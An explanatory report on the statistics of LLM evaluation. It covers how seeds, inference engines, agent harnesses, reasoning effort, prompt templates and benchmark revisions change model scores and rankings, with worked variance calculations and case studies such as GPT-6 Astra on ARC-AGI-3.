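More runs shrink only the error contributed by W, the average variance between runs on the same question, and not the error contributed by V, the variance in accuracy between questions. With overall accuracy p, V and W add up to p(1 − p), so the published results are enough to estimate both. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 52.3% on the 30 questions of AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between seeds. That gives W = 30 × 0.063² = 0.119 and V = 0.249 − 0.119 = 0.130.

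| Runs per question | Typical change if someone repeats the test on the same 30 questions | Standard error for questions of this kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.3 points | 9.1 points |
| 10 | 2.0 points | 6.9 points |
| 64 | 0.8 points | 6.6 points |

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for small tests. Ten runs make the result much easier to reproduce, but they do far less to support a claim about mathematical ability in general. Even with ten runs, the evaluator would need about 360 questions to bring the standard error down to 2 points. When two models answer the same questions, some of the error from the choice of questions cancels in the comparison.

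The same calculation applies to hardware comparisons. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran models on five computing clusters, with ten seeds per cluster, and found differences of up to 8 points for an OpenRS model and 6 for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. Chance would typically produce a gap of 4 or 5 points between the best and worst clusters. The 6-point difference is therefore weak evidence of a hardware effect, and the 8-point difference is somewhat stronger evidence.

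Yuan and colleagues' results for random sampling have a similar problem. For the same DeepSeek model in BF16, the standard deviation across hardware set-ups was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 runs on each set-up and 0.4 points when they averaged 64. They attribute most of this variation to rounding. But if individual runs had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, those averages would have standard deviations of about 1.6 and 0.8 points without any hardware effect. The FP32 results, 1.2 and 0.7 points, are also about that size.

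### Errors that every run repeats

Repeated runs also can't remove an error that is the same every time. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models on six inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its text. They kept the model files, prompts, GPU and decoding settings the same and processed one request at a time, which excludes the effect of batching. These are the results for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on the 1,319 arithmetic problems of GSM8K:

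| Engine | Accuracy | Standard deviation across 12 seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformers (reference) | 78.47% | 0.00 |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 0.00 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 0.00 |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 0.00 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 0.00 |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 0.00 |

Four of the six engines gave scores within a quarter of a point of each other. The 16.6-point range comes from the other two, Ollama and LMDeploy, and mostly from their hidden defaults. Both added a marker to the start of a prompt that the researchers had already formatted. Removing it raised accuracy by 7.4 points on Ollama and 4.7 on LMDeploy, which closes nearly all of LMDeploy's gap. Ollama gave the same score in all 12 runs, so someone who used only Ollama might have considered that score exact.

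Ollama also penalised tokens that had already appeared, which discourages the model from repeating numbers, as it needs to when working through a sum. Turning off this penalty raised accuracy by 11.7 points. The gains from the two Ollama corrections add up to more than the original gap, so their effects must overlap.

Rounding and similar details had smaller effects, with no consistent direction. For example, one engine picked arbitrarily between tokens with equal scores. Changing how it broke ties moved DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, the science test, by 3.5 points, or seven of 198 questions.

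Changing the engine affected models' scores much more than their order. The order matched the reference engine's in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test. In the exception, two models swapped places on GPQA, but they were only one question apart on the engine that reversed them. In safety tests, one DeepSeek model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts changed by 8.9 points between engines. The differences persisted at temperature 0.7 and on another type of GPU.

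Evaluators who use a hosted model often can't see which engine runs it. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on many hosting services. Scores on a mathematics competition differed surprisingly between hosts, even though each score was an average of 32 runs.

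Some services, such as OpenRouter, forward requests to different hosts. Higton, Tucker and Barrie, in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, used OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos. They conclude that using an open model at temperature 0, the usual advice to social scientists, isn't enough to make such classifications reproducible. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* names faults and instability at providers as the biggest source of evaluation errors.

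Such differences don't affect every published score. Epoch AI also compared its own GPQA results with the scores developers reported for leading models and found no significant differences, but the comparison can't rule out moderate ones. With 198 questions and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is almost 3 points, so a 5-point discrepancy could go undetected.

### Tools, memory and effort

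For an agent, the protocol also includes the harness and the limits on time and tokens. Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before acting.

Epoch AI tested two models with several harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, switching harnesses changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

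The computing resources given to an agent can also affect its score. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), a second-hand account of a post by Anthropic, reports differences of up to 6 points for coding agents. If the system stops a task as soon as it exceeds its memory allowance, a brief spike in memory use is scored as a failure by the model.

A much larger difference appeared on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The test is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and its score depends on how many actions the player needs as well as whether it finishes. ARC Prize, the foundation that created the test, published the model's results from two harnesses on launch day.

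Both harnesses present the same games. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction in long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
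| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline figures differ in effort as well as harness, since 62.7% comes from maximum effort and 99.9% from high effort. At equal effort, the harness changed the score by 36 to 81 points. Effort changed Astra's score by 45 points with the Standard harness but by only 3 with the adapter, so the effect of more reasoning can't be stated without specifying the harness.

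A likely explanation is that, with the Standard harness, the model has to work out again anything it didn't write down. The cost figures fit this. At high effort, the run cost $40,705 with the Standard harness and $18,817 with the adapter. On the games Astra solved with both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. The adapter introduced preserved reasoning and compaction together, so the published results don't show how much each contributed to the gain.

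The 62.7% shows how Astra compares with other models that use the same minimal interface, while the 99.9% shows how well Astra can play with the context-management features that OpenAI designed for it, so neither figure corrects the other.

Many reports nevertheless compared the 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and says TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, the newer model scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

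The comparison with people also depends on the harness. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. That result comes from the adapter at maximum effort. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed each level. People remember their earlier thoughts without writing them down, so the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison in this respect.

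ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The human players had no such help, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

### Equal conditions or the best conditions

An evaluator can test every model under the same conditions or give each model the conditions that suit it best. Equal conditions stop a developer from gaining an advantage by putting more effort into the harness than its competitors, and they make the test easier for outsiders to repeat. Epoch AI uses consistent, documented settings across models in its own evaluations.

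But the same conditions don't suit all models equally well. An interface that discards hidden reasoning harms a model that relies on it more than one that puts everything in its notes. A single fixed temperature also favours the models that work best near it. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across tests.

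The best conditions are also closer to what customers can get, since TNW notes that the Provider Adapter uses documented features available to any developer. Safety tests offer a stronger reason to use them, because a weak harness may make a model that could carry out a cyberattack look harmless, and an attacker need not use the standard one. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level, so Astra was not the only model whose Standard score greatly understated what it could do with better software.

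The main objection to testing a model under its best conditions is that searching for them can inflate the score. If an evaluator tries ten equally good settings once each on the 30-question test, with the 6.3-point standard deviation from earlier, the highest score will on average be nearly 10 points above the model's true accuracy. Averaging ten runs per setting reduces the excess to about 3 points. Choosing the setting on one set of questions and reporting the score on another removes the excess.

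Two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Astra scored above 96% with the adapter at all six effort levels, so chance can't explain much of that result. But the choice of effort level affected the published figure. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which matches Astra's adapter score at maximum effort, while the final announcement gave 99.99%, close to its score at high effort.

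ARC Prize now plans to publish both results for each model, with the conditions labelled. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes the same for model releases in general, with an outside auditor running both the company's own set-up and a standard one. Running both costs more, and it doesn't settle which result should be used for ranking.

Another option is to fix the budget and let each developer choose the harness. For Astra, that would have favoured the adapter. Under a $20,000 limit for the whole test, four of the six adapter runs would have qualified, but none of the Standard runs would have, because the cheapest cost $26,098.

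## How can the effect of the protocol be separated from the effect of the model?

An evaluator can separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of the model by running several models on the same set of prompts. The results show whether a prompt lowers every model's score by the same amount, which doesn't affect comparisons between models, or lowers only one model's score, which does. An evaluator who uses only one prompt can't tell these cases apart.

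### Splitting up a score

Write X(m, p) for the score of model m under prompt p. A standard statistical model splits it into five parts:

X(m, p) = μ + α(m) + β(p) + γ(m, p) + ε

Here μ is the overall mean. The model effect α is how far the model's average lies above or below that mean, and the prompt effect β is how far the prompt's average does. The interaction γ is how much better or worse this model does with this prompt than expected from μ, α and β. The error ε is chance variation between runs.

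In an invented example, two models take the same test under three prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| Model B | 74 | 78 | 73 | 75 |
| Mean | 77 | 74 | 74 | 75 |

Both models average 75, so their model effects are zero. The prompt effects are +2, −1 and −1. For model A under prompt 2, these predict 75 + 0 − 1 = 74. The actual score is 70, which leaves an interaction of −4. The other interactions follow in the same way:

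| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | +3 | −4 | +1 |
| Model B | −3 | +4 | −1 |

Each part's contribution to the variation is the sum of its squares over the six scores. This is 0 for the models, 2 × (4 + 1 + 1) = 12 for the prompts, and 2 × (9 + 16 + 1) = 52 for the interaction. The total is 64, so the interaction accounts for 81% of the variation.

Subtracting one model's score from the other's under the same prompt gives

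X(A, p) − X(B, p) = [α(A) − α(B)] + [γ(A, p) − γ(B, p)] + error

The prompt effect has dropped out of the formula, so A would still lead by 6 points under prompt 1 even if that prompt became so confusing that both models lost 20 points. The interaction remains, and here it changes which model leads. A leads by 6 points under prompt 1, trails by 8 under prompt 2 and leads by 2 under prompt 3.

With only one run per combination, an evaluator can't tell interaction from error, because both are in the variation left after the other parts are subtracted. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies this kind of statistical model to LLM judges, therefore scores everything three times. It also shows that adding test items doesn't reduce the interaction between systems and judges. If a judge favours one system, a longer test only measures that favouritism more precisely. Likewise, adding test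 items doesn't reduce the interaction between systems and prompts.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler split into trait, method and error. However, its formula has no separate term for interaction, the part that can reverse a comparison.

### Many prompts, and how to summarise them

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, made the case for testing with many prompts. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write new instructions for 25 tasks, ten from LMentry (simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter) and 15 from BIG-bench Hard. The model either reworded the original instruction or first described the task and then wrote instructions from that description. A human annotator rejected 10% of the results for LMentry and 16% for BIG-bench Hard. About 219 templates per task remained for LMentry and 147 for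 BIG-bench Hard. (The paper gives 240 and 175, but those figures match its counts before the check.)

The team then ranked 16 open models on LMentry, and 11 of them on BIG-bench Hard, under every template. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which for this many templates is almost the same as the average rank correlation between two templates. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On one task, T0pp came first under one template and ninth under another, but the researchers picked that pair of templates because its rankings disagreed most.

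Some of this disagreement probably comes from the scorer. The team scored BIG-bench answers by exact string matching, which Hua and colleagues later showed can exaggerate sensitivity to prompts. Evaluators still need several prompts, because rankings from a strict scorer depend on the template.

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on its purpose. For the two invented models, the common summaries disagree:

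| Summary over the three prompts | Model A | Model B | Useful for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 75 | 75 | Describing a model's general performance |
| Best | 80 | 78 | An application with one fixed, well-tuned prompt |
| Worst | 70 | 73 | A product where a bad result is costly |
| Standard deviation | 5.0 | 2.6 | A team that expects to edit its prompts often |

The difference can be much larger with real models. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B reached 74% accuracy with its best template, tied for the highest of the models tested, but averaged 17% over all templates. A developer who finds that template and keeps it could use Falcon for this task, but someone who writes their own prompt would probably get poor results.

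Mizrahi and colleagues also combine the best score and the mean into one number:

combined score = best × [1 − (best − mean)]

Model A gets 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.760 and model B gets 0.78 × 0.97 = 0.757. These products are nearly equal even though A is better for one purpose and B for another, so the separate numbers are more useful.

The best and worst scores here, like BenchDrift's Best and Worst, depend on how many prompts the evaluator tries. Percentiles avoid this problem. For example, the score that 5% of prompts fall below stays about the same whether the evaluator tries 100 prompts or 1,000.

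### How many prompts are enough?

The number depends on the size of the interaction and on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. In the example, A's lead over B is +6, −8 and +2, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Averaging over V prompts gives a standard error of 7.2/√V for the difference between the two means:

| Prompts | Standard error of the difference |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.2 points |
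| 13 | 2.0 points |
| 52 | 1.0 point |

With three prompts, 4.2 understates the uncertainty, because three values also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. A 95% confidence interval that accounts for this extends 18 points on either side of zero.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula for the error of an average score. For one model, with no judge and a fixed temperature, its main terms are

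variance = I/N + P/V + C/(NV) + E/(NVR)

where I, P, C and E are the variances due to items, prompts, combinations of item and prompt, and repeated runs. N, V and R are the numbers of items, prompts and runs. More items shrink every term except P/V, which only more prompts can reduce.

In Messing's simulations, confidence intervals that left out this term became too narrow as he added items, so they contained the true value less often. In his applications to safety ratings and political annotation, where both judges and prompts affected the results, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

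Prompts aren't always a large source of error. On MMLU, the four wordings Messing tried gave average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Romanou and colleagues found much larger shares, but they measured single answers rather than averages and used harsher changes.

Prompts also matter more for comparing models than the 2.7% suggests. Most of the variance came from some questions being harder than others, which cancels when two models answer the same questions. The remaining variance comes mainly from differences in which questions are hard for each model, which accounted for 10.5%, and from any part of the 2.7% that is interaction between model and prompt. Prompts could therefore cause up to about a fifth of the error in a comparison.

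### The cost of more prompts

Testing each item with 100 prompts takes 100 times as many model calls as testing it with one. An evaluator who needs only the mean can use many prompts without extra calls by drawing a random template for each item, as Mizrahi and colleagues did with OpenAI's models. Each item still gets one answer, but each template affects only a few items instead of the whole test. The team repeated the procedure 20 times for a more precise estimate. When comparing models, an evaluator should give each model the same template on the same item so that shared prompt effects cancel.

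To find the best template, they tried all of them on ten items, ran the top 100 on another ten, and ran only the top ten on the rest. With 175 templates and 100 items, that takes 3,550 answers instead of 17,500. A good template could be dropped if it happens to score poorly on its first 20 items.

Neither shortcut gives the full distribution of scores over prompts. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method for estimating this distribution. Given a fixed pool of templates and a limit on the number of model answers, PromptEval chooses which template to try on which item so that all templates are used about equally often, and so are all items.

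It then fits a model of the results, in which each template i has an ease t(i) and each item j has a difficulty d(j):

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(t(i) − d(j)))

This lets the method estimate how a template would do on items it was never tried on. If a template did well on items where most others did badly, the fitted model gives it a high ease and predicts good results on the remaining items too. More advanced versions also use features of the template's text, so that results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

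Finally, PromptEval estimates the accuracy for each template by combining the real answers with the predictions for the missing ones. Suppose the language model has answered 20 of 100 items with one template and got 15 right, and the fitted model predicts 56 correct answers on the other 80. The estimated accuracy for that template is (15 + 56)/100 = 71%. Sorting the estimates for all templates gives the distribution, from which the evaluator can read the median or any other percentile.

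Maia Polo and colleagues checked the method against complete results for 15 open models under 100 templates on MMLU. It accurately estimated the distribution of scores across templates with about as much computation as two ordinary runs, and they put the requirement at two to four runs across three benchmarks. Estimating the median took as few as 200 answers per task, under 1% of the full grid. Very high and very low percentiles took more, so the worst case requires the most answers to estimate.

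The basic version of PromptEval assumes that an easier template helps on every item. Meincke and colleagues found questions on which the same two openings had opposite effects, so the assumption can't be exactly true. The errors partly cancel in a template's average, but PromptEval shouldn't be used to predict which individual answers will change.

In the complete MMLU results, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best model under every template when accuracy was averaged over all 57 subjects. Within single subjects, most models' accuracy varied by around 10 points between templates, and no set of templates suited all models. One prompt is therefore enough to find the overall leader when models are as far apart as these, but it may not be enough to find the best model for law questions.

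Messing instead runs a small pilot to find the largest source of error, then spends the budget on reducing it. For safety ratings, the largest source was the judge. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while a full design at 120 times the cost reduced it by only another 5%. For MMLU, his method added questions first and then prompts, and ended with about half the error of a design that used one prompt. But the experiment had only 200 questions, and the one-prompt design stopped improving when they ran out. The full MMLU has about 14,000, so an evaluator could usually keep adding questions for much longer.

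Asking each question three times under one prompt was the least useful way to spend the money, giving 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of Messing's design at every budget.

### CreditAudit's grades for stability

Song and colleagues propose reporting every score with a measure of how much it varies between prompts. For CreditAudit, they gave 13 models the same questions from GPQA, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and MMLU-Pro under ten standing instructions. The published scores are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 questions per test. They report each model's mean score and standard deviation across the ten instructions. In imitation of credit ratings, they grade the most stable quarter of models AAA and the least stable quarter BBB.

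The table shows seven of the 13 models, with the lowest and highest of their ten overall scores.

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Grade | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed-1.6 | 81.9 | 1.24 | AAA | 80.3 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.1 | 0.72 | AAA | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 70.8 | 0.63 | AAA | 69.7 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.3 | 2.63 | BBB | 63.3 | 70.3 |
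| GLM-4.5 | 66.8 | 1.51 | AA | 64.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.1 | 1.30 | AAA | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.2 | 2.09 | BBB | 26.3 | 33.0 |

All 130 overall scores are public. Under the split described at the start of this section, the choice of model accounts for 98.4% of their variation, the shared prompt effect for 0.3%, and interaction and error together for 1.3%. The model share is so high because the models' scores range from 30% to 82%, and a different selection of models would change it, as with the variance shares in the VIBE study.

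The small remainder matters when models have similar scores. For example, Flash-Lite has a higher mean than GLM-4.5, but GLM-4.5 scored higher under six of the ten instructions.

Song and colleagues note that the average over all models hardly changes between instructions (it runs from 60.3 to 62.7), and conclude that the fluctuations show how sensitive each model is. Random error would also leave that average almost flat, and CreditAudit can't rule it out because it ran each combination only once. If every answer were an independent draw at the model's average accuracy, overall scores would have a standard deviation of 2.2 to 2.8 points across identical runs, depending on the model. Real noise is smaller, because models get many questions right or wrong every time, so these figures are upper limits. But none of the 13 standard deviations observed across instructions exceeds its model's limit,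 so they don't prove that the instructions affected the overall scores.

The grades are also uncertain, because a standard deviation from ten values is a rough estimate. For GLM-4.5's standard deviation of 1.51, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.8, which covers all four grades.

Flash-Lite's scores on MMLU-Pro varied more across the ten instructions than chance can explain. It scored between 71% and 77% with eight of them, but 51% and 45% with the other two. Chance would produce a standard deviation of at most 4.6 points, and the actual figure is 11.1. The scorer may be a cause, although Song and colleagues argue that their fixed rule for extracting answers excludes it. A fixed rule can miss answers in an unexpected format, so someone would have to read Flash-Lite's replies to check whether this happened.

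For agents and other high-stakes uses, the team recommends choosing a stability grade first and then the model with the highest mean score in that grade. Under that rule, a buyer would choose Qwen3-32B over Flash-Lite, even though Flash-Lite's lowest overall score is higher than Qwen3-32B's highest. A low standard deviation doesn't help if the model consistently scores lower. Comparing the models' lowest scores on the relevant test works better. It would still show a buyer that Flash-Lite can do worse on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-32B never fell below 57%.

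### A ranking that its author took apart

Even with many test cases and repeated runs, the analysis can decide who comes first. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight open models by how consistently they listed the rules and conditions in a prompt when asked more than once. He then examined seven of his own claims and assumptions:

| Claim or assumption | Result of the audit |
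| --- | --- |
| gpt-oss:120b is the least consistent model | Holds: last in 99% of resamples |
| minimax-m2.1 is the most consistent model | Not supported: first in 68% |
| The way of merging repeated measurements doesn't matter | Four of eight models' results change |
| Results settle after a certain number of runs | True in 50 or 80 of 98 cases, depending on the tolerance |
| DeepSeek and Zhipu models are inaccessible | Withdrawn: his own 60-second timeout is the likeliest cause |
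| A consistent answer is a correct one | Not supported: the two rankings differ |
| Others can repeat the study | No: the provider withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks |

For the first two rows, Sarkar used a bootstrap, which draws a new set of test prompts at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, then scores and ranks every model on that set. The more often a model keeps its place over 10,000 rounds, the less its rank depends on the particular test prompts. Each of the four middle models kept its place in only 27% to 48% of rounds. The apparent winner had results for just three test prompts, while the runner-up had 22.

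The third row involves no new data. Sarkar had measured some combinations of model and prompt more than once, and could reasonably keep either the results from the longest round of testing or the earliest results. The share of combinations that gave the same list every time was 27.6% under the first rule and 20.5% under the second. He had applied one of the rules without recording it.

This is one small study of a specialised task, and Sarkar says it can't show how often other evaluations would fail such an audit. Some of the failures are ordinary mistakes, such as the timeout. But the bootstrap takes almost no extra work once the scores exist, and it works equally well for prompt templates. An evaluator who has tested models under 20 templates can resample the templates and check whether the top model still ranks first.

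### Which prompts should count?

All these methods take a set of prompts as given, and the result depends on that set. Suppose users of the two invented models write most of their requests in the style of one prompt, and 10% in each of the other two styles:

| Share of requests like prompts 1, 2 and 3 | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 78.5 | 74.3 |
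| 10%, 80%, 10% | 71.5 | 77.1 |

More testing cannot decide between these rows, because each applies to different users. Song and colleagues define capability as an average over "reasonable" protocols, but their ten instructions are a practical approximation of that set. Maia Polo and colleagues list the choice of prompts among the questions they leave open.

Researchers also disagree about which variants belong in the set. Messing requires that all variants keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, so that they measure the same thing. He would treat an instruction to reason step by step as a separate condition. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) instead treats a basic prompt, a step-by-step prompt and one that imitates a document search as a sample of common prompting strategies, and averages over them.

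The narrower set suits a claim about what the model can do under stated conditions, and the wider one suits a claim about what people get using any strategy they like. However, the wider set's average may not match the results anyone gets. Messing counts different agent harnesses as prompt variants, which seems inconsistent with his own requirement. For example, averaging GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores at high effort gives 77%, a result nobody using either harness would see.

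The way researchers produce prompts also limits what the set can represent. Most use a language model to paraphrase them, and Romanou and colleagues suspect that these paraphrases may be easier for models because they standardise the language. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the 5th percentile of scores across prompts to estimate what users without prompting skills would get. This works only if the set includes prompts like the ones those users write, and a set of tidy templates that differ only in colons and line breaks doesn't.

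For a product that already has users, a random sample of their real requests would be the most defensible set of prompts, though privacy may prevent its use and the requests will change over time. A public leaderboard has no single group of users to sample from, but its operators can fix the set of prompts before seeing any scores, which stops them from choosing prompts that favour one model. They can also check whether the ranking changes when they weight the styles of prompt differently.

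## When can results from different studies be compared?

Readers can safely compare two models' results from different studies if both studies used the same items, protocol and scorer, or if the gap between the results is larger than differences between the studies could cause. Otherwise the gap may come from the tests rather than the models. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on one widely quoted index fell from 61 to 53 within about a week in September 2026 because the index had changed.

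### Same prompt or separate prompts

Suppose that changing the prompt moves all models' scores together with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the interaction, which is specific to each pairing of model and prompt, has a standard deviation of 2. If one study tests models A and B under the same prompt, the shared effect cancels and only the two interactions remain, so the standard deviation of the difference is

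√(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points

If A's score comes from one study and B's from another study with its own prompt, nothing cancels:

√(3² + 2² + 3² + 2²) = 5.1 points

Sampling error comes on top of both figures. The table shows what they mean for a reader if the effects follow a normal distribution.

| | Same prompt | Separate prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 2.8 points | 5.1 points |
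| Chance that the worse model scores higher, if the true gap is 4 points | 8% | 22% |
| Gap needed to rule out equal models at the 95% level | 5.5 points | 10.0 points |

Averaging over ten prompts in each study would cut 5.1 points to 1.6, but someone reading two finished studies can't add prompts to them.

Differences in the harness can affect results more than differences in the prompt. Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Two sources give results for the same pair of models on version 2.0: OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5, as reported in AI Insight Log's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks*, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which used one harness, Terminus 2, for both models.

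| Source of the scores | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch table | 82.7% | 69.4% | 13.3 points |
| Terminus 2 for both models | 73.2% | 68.5% | 4.7 points |

Opus scored almost the same in both, while GPT-5.5 lost 9.5 points. The harness probably explains much of that loss, because GPT-5.5 also does worse with Terminus 2 on the next version of the test, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The official leaderboard lists it at 83.4% with OpenAI's own Codex software and 78.2% with Terminus 2.

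### One name, several measurements

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on about a dozen tests. OpenAI used version 4.1.1 in its launch table for Astra, and Artificial Analysis published version 4.3 soon afterwards.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12 |
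| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −14 |

Most of the fall comes from harder tests. In version 4.2, released between these two, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science test GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly reached its ceiling, and added GDP.pdf, which gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion. Sol scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, according to OpenAI, and 28.2% on GDP.pdf.

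Version 4.3 then replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0, weighted at 10%. OpenAI reported 88.8% for Sol on the old version, and Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% on the new one, so this replacement alone could account for about 5 of Sol's 14 points.

The changes didn't affect all models equally. Astra moved from fourth of these five models to joint first, and across the three versions its lead over Sol grew from 0.3 points to 4 and then to 6. Subtracting a constant from the old scores therefore can't convert them into new ones.

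Results reported under the same test name can also be scored differently. In AutomationBench, agents complete business tasks that each have several objectives. Artificial Analysis reported that Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit for completed objectives, and 41.6% when a task counted only if the agent met every objective and broke no rule. OpenAI reported 41.4%, which is close to the second figure. Astra leads Sol by about 9 points with partial credit, but by 23 in OpenAI's table.

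The same improvement can look larger when scored by full completion than by partial credit. If a task has ten objectives and a model meets each one independently with probability q, the average partial credit is q and the full completion rate is q¹⁰. Raising q from 90% to 95% therefore raises partial credit by 5 points and full completion from 35% to 60%.

Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, is a partial-credit score. It comes from a subset of tasks that work without internet access, in a version dated 8 August 2026. A full-completion score on the whole test would measure something different, and there is no fixed conversion between the two. According to OpenAI's footnotes, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports scores from a third variant, with modified tasks and grading. OpenAI instead compared Astra with Claude scores obtained under the official settings.

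Corrections to a test cause the same problem as deliberate redesigns. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Tier 4, the hardest level, shrank to 43 problems. Scores from before and after the update come from different sets of problems, and some of the problems in both sets have different correct answers.

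### A new task suite and a new curve

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, changed twice in early 2026. First, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also revised 53 tasks and moved to different evaluation software. It published old and new estimates for these seven models, in minutes:

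| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise. The time horizons of older models fell and those of newer ones rose, so the trend since 2023 became steeper, with a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165. METR calls this 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means a 26% higher growth rate.

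The second change was to METR's analysis and involved no new test runs. METR fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Estimates from February and April 2026 therefore aren't directly comparable, even on the same tasks.

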